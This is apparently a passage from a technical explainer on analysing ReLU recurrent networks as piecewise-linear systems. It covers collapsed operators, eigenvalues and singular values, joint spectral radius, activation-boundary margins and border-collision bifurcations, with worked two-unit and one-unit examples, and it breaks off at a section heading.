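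If A is not zero, we have to keep the values before clipping, because the next step uses the negative values of inactive units, which h_t does not contain. Each inactive unit also contributes its own entry of A as an eigenvalue of the step matrix, instead of the zero it would contribute in an ordinary ReLU network.

### Rescaling the hidden units

The matrix in the last table is the hand-built network's W after rescaling its units. Doubling everything unit 2 receives and halving everything it sends out doubles its value at every step but leaves the outputs the same. This works because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor, a property *Path-SGD* (2015) calls non-negative homogeneity.

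To write this for all units at once, put a positive factor for each unit on the diagonal of a matrix S. The new weights are

U' = S U, b' = S b, W' = S W S^{-1}, V' = V S^{-1}.

The new state is S h_t, the masks are unchanged, and the factor S^{-1} in V' cancels S at the output. In a feedforward network, every unit in every layer can have its own factor, but Neyshabur and colleagues prove that a hidden unit in a recurrent network must have the same factor at every time step, because all the steps share W. The factors must also be positive, since a negative one would swap the unit's active and inactive sides.

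Diagonal matrices can change places in a product, so S passes through the masks and the collapsed operator becomes

Φ'(s, T) = S Φ(s, T) S^{-1}.

Such a change preserves the eigenvalues, and therefore the spectral radius, as well as the rank, but it generally changes the singular values. If we multiply the scale of unit 2 by k in the hand-built network, the eigenvalues of W remain -2 and 0 while its largest singular value becomes k + 1/k. This singular value is 2 for the original network, 2.5 for k = 2 and 10.1 for k = 10, although all three networks compute the same function. The singular values of VΦ, which maps a hidden state to the output scores, also depend on the scale, but those of V K_s, which maps an input to the scores, do not.

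Training does not lead to a preferred scale. *Path-SGD* shows that ordinary gradient descent updates equivalent networks differently, so they can compute very different functions after a single step. We therefore need a common scale before comparing singular values between networks or how close two units are to switching. ARC rescales its two-unit network so that every entry of U is 1 or -1. This fails for a unit whose input weight is about zero, such as one in the 432-parameter network.

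*A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) describes an alternative for feedforward networks that visits the units in order and rescales each one so that its incoming weights and bias have a combined norm of 1. This procedure does not carry over directly to a recurrent network. Rescaling a unit changes the incoming weights of the units it feeds, and the connections form loops, so no order visits every unit after all of its inputs.

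### Computing and checking the operator

Working backwards from the last step gives every K_s in a single pass, because each Φ(s, T) is the previous product times one more factor on the right. In the pseudocode below, diag(a > 0) is the diagonal matrix with 1 where the entry of a is positive and 0 elsewhere.

```
h = h0
for t = 0 to T-1:
    a = W h + U x[t] + b
    D[t+1] = diag(a > 0)
    h = D[t+1] a

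P = I                          # Φ(T, T)
beta = 0
for s = T-1 down to 0:
    K[s] = P D[s+1] U
    beta = beta + P D[s+1] b
    P = P D[s+1] W             # now Φ(s, T)

check: h = P h0 + sum of K[s] x[s] + beta
check: K[s] = derivative of h with respect to x[s]
```

The two sides of the first check should agree up to rounding error, to about 16 significant digits in double precision and 7 in single. We should measure the error relative to the largest term in the sum, because large terms of opposite sign can cancel. A bigger discrepancy usually comes from a bug, such as a mask shifted by one step or a transposed matrix.

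The comparison should use the hidden state as well as the output, because in the hand-built network the wrong masks can give the right scores. If the masks are derived rather than recorded from the run, the code should also check that every value before clipping has the sign its mask implies. Applying a ReLU on top of the mask, as Keane's code does at the step where the second input arrives, can hide a mistake. If the mask treats a unit as active when its value is negative, the extra ReLU sets that value to zero, and the formula is no longer the linear map under study.

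The second check uses the derivative of h_T with respect to x_s. By the chain rule, this is the product of the derivatives of the individual steps. *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that the ReLU slopes enter this product as diagonal matrices of zeros and ones, which are the masks. The derivative is therefore K_s, so automatic differentiation software can test the operator without using any of the code that built it.

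The derivative check does not test β, because the derivative of a constant is zero. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence driven mask design for self-supervised seismic denoising* (2023) writes a network's output as its matrix of derivatives times the input, plus a "net bias" that is zero if the network has no biases. Subtracting the product of that matrix and the input from the actual final state therefore gives an independent value for β.

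Automatic derivatives are unreliable when the input to a ReLU is exactly zero. This happens often in tests with simple inputs, because a network without biases stays at zero until the first nonzero input arrives. For example, when the hand-built network is given the input (0, 1), both units receive zero at the first step. Software that sets the ReLU's slope at zero to 0 then computes a derivative of (0, 0) with respect to x_0. The true derivative is (-1, 1), as it is everywhere else. The first check misses this error because the wrong coefficient multiplies an input of zero. Changing x_0 to 0.1 and then to -0.1 reveals it. The scores are (0.9, -0.9) and (1.1, -1.1), and dividing their difference by 0.2 gives (-1, 1).

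## Reading the operator with eigenvalues, singular values and spectral radius

The eigenvalues of a collapsed operator are useful when the same masks repeat, and its singular values are useful when a stretch of steps happens only once.

| Question | Quantity |
|---|---|
| Does the state decay, persist or grow while one pattern repeats? | Absolute values of the eigenvalues of D W |
| Does it decay, persist or grow while a cycle of p patterns repeats? | The same for the product over the whole cycle, raised to the power 1/p |
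| Does it oscillate, and how fast? | Angles of the complex eigenvalues |
| How much can the steps from s to T amplify a state? | Largest singular value of Φ(s, T) D_s |
| How many directions of the state affect the output? | Number of nonzero singular values of V Φ(s, T) D_s |

The factor D_s removes directions that h_s cannot have, because the units that are inactive at step s are at zero.

### The exact solution while one pattern lasts

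Suppose the mask D and the input x stay constant for a while. Let M = D W and g = D(U x + b). Each step is then h_{t+1} = M h_t + g, and t steps after step s the state is

h_{s+t} = M^t h_s + (I + M + ... + M^{t-1}) g.

If M has a full set of eigenvectors v_1, ..., v_d, we can write h_s as c_1 v_1 + ... + c_d v_d and g as g_1 v_1 + ... + g_d v_d. The solution becomes

h_{s+t} = sum over j of [λ_j^t c_j + (1 + λ_j + ... + λ_j^{t-1}) g_j] v_j.

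Each direction now evolves separately. If λ_j is below 1 in absolute value, the old content c_j fades and the component settles at g_j/(1 - λ_j). An eigenvalue of 0.9 halves the old content in about 7 steps, and one of 0.995 takes about 138. If λ_j equals 1, the network keeps c_j indefinitely and adds g_j at every step. It can then count or sum its inputs exactly, but any unwanted bias in that direction also accumulates without limit.

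Complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in pairs, r(cos θ ± i sin θ). A pair rotates the state in a plane by the angle θ at each step and scales it by r, so a full turn takes 2π/θ steps. The ReLU often stops the rotation before it completes a turn. For example, in a two-unit network without biases whose W rotates by 36 degrees and scales by 0.9, the state moves from (1, 0) to (0.73, 0.53) and then to (0.25, 0.77). The next values before clipping are (-0.22, 0.69), so unit 1 switches off. It stays off, and unit 2's activation then shrinks by a factor of 0.73 per step. The eigenvalues correspond to an oscillation with a period of ten steps, but the network completes less than a third of a turn.

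Without biases or inputs, a rotation within one region always ends with the state crossing a boundary, unless another component, with a positive real eigenvalue at least as large as the modulus r of the rotation's complex eigenvalues, keeps every unit above zero. With a bias, the state can rotate around a point well inside the region and never reach a boundary.

Some matrices have too few eigenvectors for this formula. The simplest case has an eigenvector v and a second vector w with M w = λw + v, which gives

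M^t w = λ^t w + t λ^{t-1} v.

The factor t can make the state grow temporarily even if λ is below 1. Eisenmann and colleagues give a closed-form solution for PLRNNs that covers this case, but they factor λ^t out of the whole expression. If λ is zero, their version vanishes after one step, whereas the correct one still contains v. This does not affect their work because they assume an invertible map, which has no zero eigenvalues. In an ordinary ReLU network, every inactive unit contributes a zero eigenvalue, so we need the version above.

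### Why the eigenvalues of W can mislead

If the masks repeat with period p, the product of the p masked matrices replaces M. Starting at a different point in the cycle can change the product but not its nonzero eigenvalues, for the same reason that D W and W D have the same nonzero eigenvalues.

The hand-built two-unit network holds a positive impulse at its original size for as long as it runs, although the eigenvalue of -2 in its W suggests that some states grow 1,024-fold in ten steps. After the impulse, the masks alternate between 10 and 01. The operator that takes h_1 to h_3 is therefore D_3 W D_2 W, where D_2 keeps unit 2 and D_3 keeps unit 1. Its rows are (1, -1) and (0, 0), and its eigenvalues are 1 and 0. The eigenvector for 1 is (1, 0), the direction of h_1, so applying the operator leaves h_1 unchanged.

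The eigenvalues for a single mask can also mislead. With only unit 1 active, D W has the eigenvalue -1 for the direction (1, 0), which suggests a value that changes sign at every step. But a ReLU unit cannot have a negative value, so unit 1 switches off and unit 2 holds the value instead.

Trained networks have the same discrepancy. Fanthomme and Monasson (2021), in *Low-Dimensional Manifolds Support Multiplexed Integrations in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks of 1,000 ReLU units to output a running total of their input that decays by a factor γ at each step. They found two groups of units with almost no overlap, one active when the total is positive and the other when it is negative. The vector of values before clipping is proportional to the total and stays on a line with direction L.

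The conditions for perfect integration are that W maps ReLU(L) to γL and ReLU(-L) to -γL. Only one of these two parts is present at any time, so the total is multiplied by γ at each step. But L is the first part minus the second, so W maps L to 2γL. With γ = 0.995, the unmasked W has an eigenvalue of 1.99, which would nearly double the total at each step, while the actual network loses 0.5% of it.

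### Single steps and products of steps

In the hand-built network's step from pattern 10 to pattern 01, the matrix D_2 W has rows (0, 0) and (1, -1), with eigenvalues 0 and -1. The eigenvalue -1 belongs to the direction (0, 1), but unit 2 is inactive before the step, so the state has no component in that direction. Restricting the matrix to the unit that is active before the step gives D_2 W D_1, which has rows (0, 0) and (1, 0) and both eigenvalues equal to zero.

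The step copies the value of unit 1 to unit 2 unchanged, and the largest singular value, 1, gives this gain. The eigenvalues are zero because the matrix reads from one unit and writes to another, so an analyst who looked only at them might wrongly conclude that the step erases the state. Applying the matrix twice does give zero, but the network never does that because its next step has a different mask.

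The restriction also corrects the singular values. Without it, the largest singular value of D_2 W is √2, attained only for states proportional to (1, -1). In general, multiplying Φ(s, T) by D_s on the right does not change what the network computes, but it can change the operator's singular values and, unless the steps form a complete cycle, its nonzero eigenvalues.

Multiplying the spectral radii of separate steps doesn't give the spectral radius of their product either. Let W have rows (0, 2) and (2, 0), and let the masks alternate between 01 and 10. Mask 01 gives a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0), and mask 10 gives one with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0). Each matrix has a spectral radius of 0, but their product has a spectral radius of 4. Starting from (1, 0), the state becomes (0, 2), then (4, 0), then (0, 8).

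In this example, the inactive unit's input is exactly zero, so the run lies on an activation boundary. Giving each unit a self-weight of -0.1 moves the run off the boundary. The spectral radius of each separate matrix rises to 0.1, while that of the product remains 4.

The spectral radii of individual steps can also overstate growth. If W is 2I, so that each unit doubles its own value, masks 10 and 01 each give a matrix with spectral radius 2. The product of these two matrices is zero, because the unit active at one step is inactive at the next.

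Largest singular values give a valid bound because the largest singular value of a matrix product is at most the product of its factors' largest singular values. If every masked step has a largest singular value below some fixed number smaller than 1, the state must decay. A spectral radius below 1 at every step does not guarantee decay when the masks change.

Growth or decay accumulates over steps, so we need to convert spectral radii to per-step values before comparing products of different lengths. For a product over n steps, we take the nth root. A spectral radius of 4 over two steps is 2 per step, while 6 over five steps is about 1.43 per step. A spectral radius of 0.6 over ten steps is about 0.95 per step, which is slower decay than 0.9 over one step. This conversion is meaningful for spectral radii only when the product covers complete repetitions of a cycle. For a stretch that does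 not repeat, we can take the nth root of the largest singular value to get the maximum average gain per step.

### Growth before decay

Even when one pattern repeats and every eigenvalue has magnitude below 1, the state can grow before it decays. Suppose W has rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.8), there are no biases, and the state starts at (0, 1). Both units are active from the first step on, so the mask stays the same. The eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.8, but unit 1 rises from 0 to 1 after one step, peaks at 2.69 after six, and falls back below 1 at step 22.

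The eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (10, -1), which are less than 6 degrees apart. The starting state is ten times the first minus the second, so two large components cancel almost completely. Because they decay at different rates, they stop cancelling, and the state grows even though both components shrink.

This can happen with any non-normal matrix, which is one without a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. In a normal matrix, the singular values equal the absolute values of the eigenvalues, so no state can grow if these are all below 1. Masking a symmetric W usually makes it non-normal, but restricting it to active units on both sides, as D W D, makes it symmetric again. For pattern 10 in the hand-built network, this lowers the largest singular value from √2 to 1, the same as the spectral radius, because the apparent amplification came entirely from an inactive unit.

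For any matrix M, the kth root of the largest singular value of M^k approaches the spectral radius as k grows. Tsitsiklis and Blondel (1997) use this identity in *The Lyapunov Exponent and Joint Spectral Radius of Pairs of Matrices* to extend the spectral radius to sets of matrices. In the example above, the root is 1.49 for one step, 1.09 for ten and 0.92 for a hundred, approaching the spectral radius of 0.9. A network that reads out its answer after ten steps may therefore depend mostly on transient growth. It also doesn't need eigenvalues very close to 1, since an eigenvalue of 0.9 still leaves 35% of a value after ten steps, and large output weights can compensate for the loss.

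### Directions that reach the output

Part of the state may have no effect on the answer, however well the network preserves it. The singular values of V Φ(s, T) D_s measure the effect of each direction on the output scores. A direction with a singular value of zero has no effect on the scores while the masks stay the same.

In the hand-built network, V Φ(0, 2) has rows (1, -1) and (-1, 1) in all four regions. Its singular values are 2 and 0, and the 0 corresponds to the direction (1, 1), which W and V both map to zero.

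The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, and it cannot exceed the smallest number of units active at any step in the stretch. If only three of 16 units are active at some step, at most three independent quantities can pass through that step, whatever the weights are.

When the answer is the position with the highest score, adding the same number to every score does not change it, so we should first subtract the average row of V from each row. Small singular values are rarely exactly zero in trained networks, so we also need a threshold for treating them as zero. A component of size r along a direction with singular value σ changes the gap between two scores by at most √2 σr. If this is less than the usual gap between the top two scores, the direction rarely changes the answer.

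### Long runs without a repeating pattern

If the masks never settle into a cycle, no single matrix has eigenvalues that describe the whole run. We can still follow the average growth rate. The largest Lyapunov exponent is

lim (1/T) log σ_max(Φ(0, T)) as T grows,

where σ_max is the largest singular value. A positive exponent means that small differences between states grow exponentially on average, and a negative one means that they die out. The other singular values give further exponents in the same way. When one pattern repeats forever, the largest exponent is the logarithm of the spectral radius, and for a cycle it is the logarithm of the per-step value.

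The exponent averages logarithms, so it can be negative even when the average growth factor is above 1. For example, if a difference between two states doubles at each step in one region and shrinks to 0.4 of its size at each step in another, and the run spends half its time in each, the average factor is 1.2. But one step in each region multiplies the difference by 0.8, or about 0.89 per step, so the difference shrinks toward zero.

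Long products overflow or underflow, so we multiply a vector by one masked matrix at a time, record the logarithm of its length and rescale it to length 1. With a typical starting vector, the average of these logarithms approaches the largest Lyapunov exponent. If the product ever becomes exactly zero, for example because every unit is inactive at the same step, the exponent is minus infinity.

Tsitsiklis and Blondel study the version in which each matrix in the product is an independent random draw from a finite set. They prove that no algorithm can approximate this exponent for every pair of matrices, even with large error margins. The proof uses an earlier result that no algorithm can always determine whether two 48 × 48 integer matrices have some product equal to zero. If such a product exists, a random sequence will eventually contain it. They scale the matrices and add one coordinate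 so that the growth rate is small if a zero product exists and large if not. Even a rough approximation of the growth rate would then determine whether a zero product exists, contradicting the earlier result.

A network's masks depend on its state and inputs, so they are not independent draws. The theorem therefore does not apply directly to an exponent measured along one run, but it does rule out a general formula for calculating the exponent from the masked matrices and how often each mask occurs.

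### The worst possible order of patterns

We may want a guarantee that covers every run. The joint spectral radius, which Rota and Strang introduced in the early 1960s, measures the fastest long-run growth per step that any order of multiplication can produce. For a finite set of matrices, it is the limit of

max σ_max(A_t ... A_1)^{1/t}

as t grows, where the maximum covers all products of t matrices from the set. Any Lyapunov exponent for the same matrices is at most its logarithm.

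For every t, this maximum is an upper bound on the joint spectral radius. Replacing σ_max with the spectral radius of the product gives a lower bound. For the two masked versions of the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (2, 0), the lower bound is 0 and the upper bound is 2 at t = 1. Both are 2 at t = 2, so the joint spectral radius is exactly 2.

The joint spectral radius of the hand-built network can be computed exactly. Let A be the masked matrix with rows (-1, 1) and (0, 0), and B the one with rows (0, 0) and (1, -1). Then AA = AB = -A and BA = BB = -B, so every product equals its leftmost factor up to sign. Every product therefore has largest singular value √2, and no order of the two patterns can make the state grow without limit. For products of length t, the tth root of √2 approaches 1 as t grows, so the joint spectral radius is 1.

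If we include the pattern with both units active, the joint spectral radius rises to 2, because the mask then leaves W unchanged. This pattern never occurs in the hand-built network, so a worst-case calculation over all nominal masks can be far too pessimistic. This is another reason to find out first which patterns occur.

A mask never increases the length of a vector, so the joint spectral radius is at most the largest singular value of W, which is easy to compute. If this singular value is below 1, the effect of any initial state fades under every pattern sequence. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the hand-built network does not meet it.

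The bounds converge for any finite set, but the number of products grows exponentially with t. Tsitsiklis and Blondel prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the joint spectral radius of every pair of matrices unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They encode a logic puzzle with n variables and m conditions as two matrices. The joint spectral radius is at least m^{1/(n+2)} if some assignment satisfies all the conditions, and at most (m - 1)^{1/(n+2)} if none does. A polynomial-time algorithm that approximated the radius accurately enough could distinguish these two cases, which would imply P = NP.

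Deciding whether the joint spectral radius is at most 1 is even harder. *The boundedness of all products of a pair of matrices is undecidable* (Blondel and Tsitsiklis, 2000) proves that no algorithm can do this for every pair of matrices. The bounds still converge, so if the value is 1.01 or 0.99, they eventually show which side of 1 it is on. But if it is exactly 1, they may keep approaching it without ever settling the question. *It is undecidable whether the growth rate of a given bilinear system* (2022) points out that testing for a value of exactly 1 is undecidable for this reason. A network neither loses nor amplifies what it stores when the value is 1, so this difficulty affects the networks with the best memory.

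These theorems allow the matrices to come in any order, whereas a ReLU network's state determines each mask. That restriction does not always make the problem easier. Blondel and Tsitsiklis also consider a system that applies one matrix when a weighted sum of its state is at least zero and another when it is negative. They add two coordinates so that the digits of one starting number determine the order of the matrices. It is then undecidable whether every trajectory stays bounded.

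Their system can jump at the boundary between its two regions, which a ReLU network cannot do. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues prove that convergence from every starting point is undecidable for saturated linear systems, which have no such jumps. These systems multiply the state by a matrix and clip each entry to a fixed range. Two ReLU units with biases can reproduce the clipping, since ReLU(z + 1) - ReLU(z - 1) - 1 limits z to the range from -1 to 1. The result therefore carries over to ReLU recurrent networks with biases. No method can decide convergence for every such network, but it may still be easy to prove for a particular one, such as the hand-built network.

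### Near-unit eigenvalues as memory in trained networks

The closed-form solution implies that a direction with an eigenvalue near 1 can serve as memory. Researchers first built this property into the starting weights. In 2015, Le and colleagues started the recurrent weights of ReLU networks at the identity matrix and found that these networks could match long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which have components for storing information. But training can gradually destroy the property if only the starting weights enforce it.

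In *Identifying nonlinear dynamical systems with multiple time scales and long-range dependencies*, Schmidt, Koppe and colleagues (2019) divided the units of a PLRNN into memory units and ordinary ones. Throughout training, a penalty pushed each memory unit's weight on its own past value toward 1, and its bias and incoming weights from other units toward 0. They prove that the effect of an early state on a later one neither vanishes nor explodes, however long the gap, if the memory units meet these conditions exactly and the remaining units settle into a fixed point or cycle under a condition on their singular values.

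Their 40-unit networks outperformed LSTMs with about four times as many parameters on three standard memory tests. When they strengthened the penalty, more of the largest eigenvalues around the networks' fixed points clustered near 1. Networks trained with an ordinary penalty on large weights did not show this effect and performed much worse.

The clustering is weak evidence that networks discover this form of memory, because the penalty pushed them toward it. One measurement also used only the eigenvalue closest to 1 in each network, which makes a close match easier to find. The better performance is more informative. Networks trained on a simulated neuron reproduced its slow rhythms much better with the penalty, but its fast spikes hardly better, as we would expect if the memory units provided slow dynamics.

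This kind of memory is sensitive to noise, as Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge. If the eigenvalue is exactly 1, independent disturbances of typical size ε add up to about ε√t after t steps. If the eigenvalue is 0.995, they level off at about 10ε, but the network slowly loses the stored value.

Fanthomme and Monasson's integrators are a better test of what training finds by itself, because their standard training penalised only output errors. The task still specified the decay rate γ, so some direction had to decay at that rate. Fanthomme and Monasson prove that in linear networks, any eigenvalue other than γ and 0 must make no net contribution to the output. The ReLU networks closely met the corresponding conditions after training on sequences of only ten steps. Fanthomme and Monasson do not claim that this is the only possible solution.

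Their networks also show that W can have a large singular value without producing growth. For input and output weight vectors of length 1, they derive a lower bound of about 2γ max(1, s) on the largest singular value of W, where s is the scale of the desired output. With s = 10 and γ = 0.995, the bound is about 19.9, yet the stored total shrinks by 0.5% per step.

*Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs* (Brenner and Koppe, 2026) studies networks in which only some units have a ReLU. Networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative had one eigenvalue near 1, and all the others were much smaller. The corresponding direction accounted for 98% of the variance in the hidden state, and words such as "worst" and "terrible" moved the state along it. Removing every ReLU did not significantly change accuracy, so the memory in this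 task is essentially linear.

When handwritten digits were presented one pixel at a time, the network used different groups of linear regions for different digits. All the regions had eigenvalues near 1, and small differences between them gradually separated the digits. Brenner and Koppe trained with a penalty based on that of Schmidt and colleagues, so the same caution applies to these eigenvalues.

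One of their networks stored information differently. It had to repeat a sequence of eight symbols, drawn from a set of four, after a delay of 200 steps. Without input, it settled into a cycle of 100 steps, and the authors attribute its memory to where each sequence enters the path toward this cycle. But there are 65,536 possible sequences and only 100 positions on the cycle, so position on the cycle cannot fully explain the memory. The network must also preserve differences between states that are still approaching the cycle, which is only practical if those differences fade slowly. To measure how slowly, we would need the eigenvalues of the product of the matrices for all 100 steps, converted to a per-step rate.

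## What goes wrong when a unit switches on or off

A collapsed operator is exact while every unit stays on the side of zero that its mask assumes. If we change an input gradually, some unit's value before clipping eventually crosses zero. The output does not jump at that moment, because a unit about to switch off is already close to zero. But the matrix does jump, because when unit i switches at step t, D_t W gains or loses all of row i of W, however small the unit's value was.

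*Existence of n-cycles and border-collision bifurcations in piecewise-linear continuous maps* (Monfared and Durstewitz, 2019) studies PLRNNs near a single boundary. In a PLRNN, the mask is to the right of W, so the matrices on the two sides of the boundary differ in one column instead of one row. Both matrices give the same next state on the boundary, but after the state crosses it, the old matrix gives the wrong next state.

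### How the error grows

Suppose we keep using masks D̂_t after the network's real masks D_t have changed. Let ĥ_t be the predicted state and e_t = ĥ_t - h_t the error. Subtracting the real step from the predicted one gives

e_{t+1} = D̂_{t+1} W e_t + (D̂_{t+1} - D_{t+1}) a_{t+1},

where a_{t+1} holds the real values before clipping. The matrix D̂_{t+1} W carries the existing error forward, and the other term adds new error wherever the masks disagree. In a unit with the wrong mask, the new error is always -|a|, where a is the unit's value before clipping, so a wrong mask contributes an underestimate.

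If a unit's input crosses zero only slightly, the error is small at first. It fades if the assumed and actual masks differ at only one step and the assumed matrices shrink the error in the affected direction. If the masks keep differing, each mismatch adds new error, and the prediction can settle in a state the network never reaches.

### Computing the margin

The margin is the smallest change of input that brings some unit to zero. Inside a region, each value a_{t,i} is an affine function of the whole input sequence x. Its gradient r_{t,i} is row i of the matrix A_t that we built when testing pattern sequences, and the distance from x to that unit's boundary is

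|a_{t,i}| / ‖r_{t,i}‖.

Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, prove that the smallest of these distances over all units is the margin. In a recurrent network, we also take the minimum over all steps.

For the hand-built two-unit network with input (1.0, 0.6), the first-step values are 1 and -1, and the input is at a distance of 1 from their boundary. The second-step values, ±(x_1 - x_0), are -0.4 and 0.4, and their gradients have length √2. The margin is therefore 0.4/√2, or about 0.28, and the nearest boundary point is (0.8, 0.8).

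Often we want to change only one input or move along a chosen line. If we move along a unit vector u, unit i reaches zero after a distance of -a_{t,i}/(r_{t,i} · u), provided this is positive. The smallest positive distance across all units gives the first crossing. In the example, the second number alone can change by 0.4 before a unit switches. Because regions are convex, Lee and colleagues can also certify that the pattern stays the same along a whole line segment by checking that both ends have the same pattern.

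If every input may change by up to ε at once, the permitted changes form a cube. The largest safe ε for each unit is |a_{t,i}| divided by the sum of the absolute entries of r_{t,i}, rather than by the length of r_{t,i}. In the example it is 0.4/2 = 0.2. This formula avoids checking every corner of the cube, which Lee and colleagues consider intractable in high dimensions.

Rescaling the hidden units multiplies a_{t,i} and r_{t,i} by the same factor, so margins are comparable between units even though raw values are not. In a network without biases, units are exactly zero until the first nonzero input arrives, which makes their margins zero. If those early inputs are always zero, we should leave them out of x. The affected units then have zero gradient and cannot switch, so we can skip them.

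Margins tend to be small in large networks. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* proves that, for feedforward networks with random weights, the average distance to the nearest boundary is at least a constant divided by the number of units. It also finds experimentally that this average changes little during training. If we again count each unit once per step, the lower bound for ten steps is a tenth of the bound for one, though this is only a rough guide for a recurrent network.

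### One switch can cause others

The margin gives no guarantee past the first crossing. Suppose that, before clipping, unit 1 has the value x at step 1 and unit 2 has the value 0.5 - 2 ReLU(x) at step 2. At x = -0.1, unit 1 is inactive, so the gradient of unit 2 with respect to x is zero and unit 2's distance to a boundary appears infinite. But once x passes 0, unit 1 switches on and inhibits unit 2, which switches off at x = 0.25.

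In the two-unit network, many switches can happen at the same point. Add two zeros to the end of the input, and compare what happens when the second number is slightly above or well below the first:

| Input | Hidden states | Pattern sequence |
|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.6, 0, 0) | (1, 0), (0, 0.4), (0.4, 0), (0, 0.4) | 10, 01, 10, 01 |
| (1.0, 1.1, 0, 0) | (1, 0), (0.1, 0), (0, 0.1), (0.1, 0) | 10, 10, 01, 10 |

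Both units have the opposite status from the second step onward. At the crossing, where the two numbers are equal, the state is zero and stays zero, so every later boundary is at the same place.

### A network with one unit

A PLRNN with a single unit is enough to show how badly a linear analysis can fail. Let its state follow

z' = 0.5 z - 2 max(z, 0) + 1.

While the unit is inactive (z at or below 0), the map is z' = 0.5z + 1. Setting z' = z gives a fixed point at 2, where z is positive and this map no longer applies. A fixed point that lies outside the region whose map produced it is called a virtual fixed point. Because the map's slope is below 1, a linear analysis that ignores the region's boundary predicts that the state will converge to 2.

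While the unit is active, the map is z' = -1.5z + 1. Its fixed point, 0.4, lies in the region where the unit is active. The fixed point is unstable because each step multiplies the difference from 0.4 by -1.5. Under this map alone, the oscillations would grow without limit.

Neither prediction is right. Here is a run from z = -3, next to the prediction from the inactive region's map:

| Step | Actual state | Predicted state | Error |
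|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -3 | -3 | 0 |
| 1 | -0.5 | -0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | -0.125 | 1.375 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 1.688 | 0.75 |
| 5 | -0.406 | 1.844 | 2.25 |
| 6 | 0.797 | 1.922 | 1.125 |

The prediction is still correct at step 2, because the mask in a PLRNN depends on the state before the step. After that, the error halves at every step but gains another 2z whenever the actual state z is positive, so it never decays to zero.

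The real system settles into a cycle of two states. If z is the positive state, the next state is -1.5z + 1 and the one after is 0.5(-1.5z + 1) + 1 = -0.75z + 1.5. Setting this equal to z gives z = 6/7, so the other state is -2/7. The multiplier is 0.5 × (-1.5) = -0.75, so the distance from the cycle shrinks by a quarter every two steps.

Almost every run ends up in the cycle. Once the state is between -0.5 and 0, the next state is between 0.75 and 1, and the one after that is again between -0.5 and 0, so the two maps alternate forever. A run that starts near 0.4 first spirals away from it. The only runs that never reach the cycle are those that start at exactly 0.4 or land on it.

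The cycle also shows why a margin must account for later steps. The state 6/7 is about 0.86 above zero, but lowering it by 4/21 (about 0.19) brings the next state to zero.

We can write the same system in the standard notation with one unit for the positive part of z and one for the negative part. The weight matrix W has rows (-1.5, -0.5) and (1.5, 0.5), and the bias is (1, -1). On the cycle, the activation pattern alternates between 10 and 01, and the two-step operator has the eigenvalue -0.75.

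We test any computed fixed point or cycle by comparing the signs of its states with the masks we assumed. Eisenmann and colleagues call a candidate virtual if any sign disagrees, and their search algorithm, SCYFI, uses the disagreement to choose the next masks to try.

### Border-collision bifurcations

If we replace the constant 1 with a parameter c, the inactive region's fixed point is 2c. When c is negative, this point is also negative, so it is real and stable. As c rises to zero, the point reaches the boundary. When c is positive, the point is virtual, and the system settles into a cycle between -2c/7 and 6c/7.

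A bifurcation is a qualitative change in a system's behaviour as a parameter varies. In a border-collision bifurcation, the change happens because a fixed point or a point of a cycle meets an activation boundary. *Simultaneous Border-Collision and Period-Doubling Bifurcations* (2009) explains that, by continuity, the point at the collision is a fixed point of the maps on both sides. It has a separate multiplier for each map, here 0.5 and -1.5.

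This makes the change hard to predict from eigenvalues. In a smooth system, a stable fixed point gives way to a 2-cycle as its eigenvalue passes through -1, and disturbances fade more and more slowly beforehand. In the one-unit network, the eigenvalue of the stable fixed point stays at 0.5 until the collision, but the change can be predicted from the point's distance to the boundary.

What replaces the fixed point depends on the slope across the boundary. For every weight in this table, the system has the same stable fixed point, 2c, when c is negative:

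| Weight on max(z, 0) | Slope when active | Behaviour when c is positive |
|---|---|---|
| -1 | -0.5 | Stable fixed point at 2c/3 |
| -2 | -1.5 | Stable 2-cycle |
| -3 | -2.5 | Chaos |
| -3.7 | -3.2 | Stable 3-cycle |
| 1 | 1.5 | Growth without limit |

With a weight of -1, the fixed point crosses the boundary and stays stable, so the collision does little harm. With a weight of 1, there are two fixed points for negative c, a stable one at 2c and an unstable one at -2c. As c rises to zero, they meet at zero and disappear. *Resonance near Border-Collision Bifurcations in Piecewise-Smooth, Continuous Maps* (2010) calls these collisions "persistence" and "fold", respectively. *Differentiable conjugacies for one-dimensional maps* (2023) notes that such a fold resembles the saddle-node bifurcation of smooth systems.

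If one slope is between 0 and 1 and the other is below -1, the new behaviour must be periodic or chaotic, according to *Nonlinear Instabilities in Computer Network Dynamics* (2025). It is chaotic for a weight of -3 and c = 1, for example. The state eventually stays between -1.5 and 1, and a negative state is always followed by a positive one. A step from a negative state halves any small difference between two runs, but the next step multiplies it by 2.5, so small differences grow on average by at least a factor of 1.25 every two steps.

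Monfared and Durstewitz give a condition that implies the 3-cycle in the table. If the inactive slope a is positive, a cycle with one active and two inactive steps exists when the active slope is below -(1 + a)/a, which is -3 here. They also show how a larger PLRNN can contain a one-unit map of this kind. If the switching unit gets no input from other units, it follows its own one-dimensional map and drives the rest.

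More outcomes are possible in larger networks. Banerjee and Grebogi, in *Border Collision Bifurcations in Two Dimensional Piecewise Smooth Maps*, find eleven types of border collision in two dimensions. In one of the two-dimensional systems that Eisenmann and colleagues analyze, a stable 2-cycle and a stable 3-cycle simultaneously replace a stable fixed point, and the starting state determines which cycle a run reaches. Simpson (2022), in *Border-collision bifurcations from stable fixed points to any number of coexisting chaotic attractors*, proves that in two or more dimensions a single collision can replace a stable fixed point with any number of separate chaotic attractors. This happens throughout open sets of parameters, so it doesn't require exact parameter values.

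### What bifurcations do to training

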